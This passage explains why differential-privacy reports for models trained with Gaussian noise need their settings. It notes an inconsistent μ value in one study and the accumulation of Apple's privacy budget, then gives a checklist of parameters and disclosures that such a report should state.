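Readers need the settings σ, q and T to catch mistakes in a summary such as μ. Gomez and colleagues give μ = 1.57 for the image-classification run in their text but 1.3 in one of their tables. The run would meet the hospital's 1 percent target at 1.3 but not at 1.57. The reported settings support 1.57.

The period matters as well. Cyffers recalls that Apple's first deployment advertised a budget of 1 but allowed 16 per person per day, so the total grew quickly. A report on a model trained with Gaussian noise should state at least:

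- what one record is (an example, a document or a person), and whether neighbouring datasets differ by adding, removing or replacing one
- the noise multiplier σ, the clipping norm C, the sampling rate q, the number of steps T, and how the code actually forms its batches
- who sees the individual updates, who sees only the sum, and against whom the guarantee holds
- μ and its regret, or the trade-off curve where μ fits badly, with ε and δ for comparison
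- the total over all releases from the same data, including tuning runs, and the period it covers
- the secret considered, the estimate of κ and the evidence for it, and the resulting cap, with a second cap for a κ ten times larger
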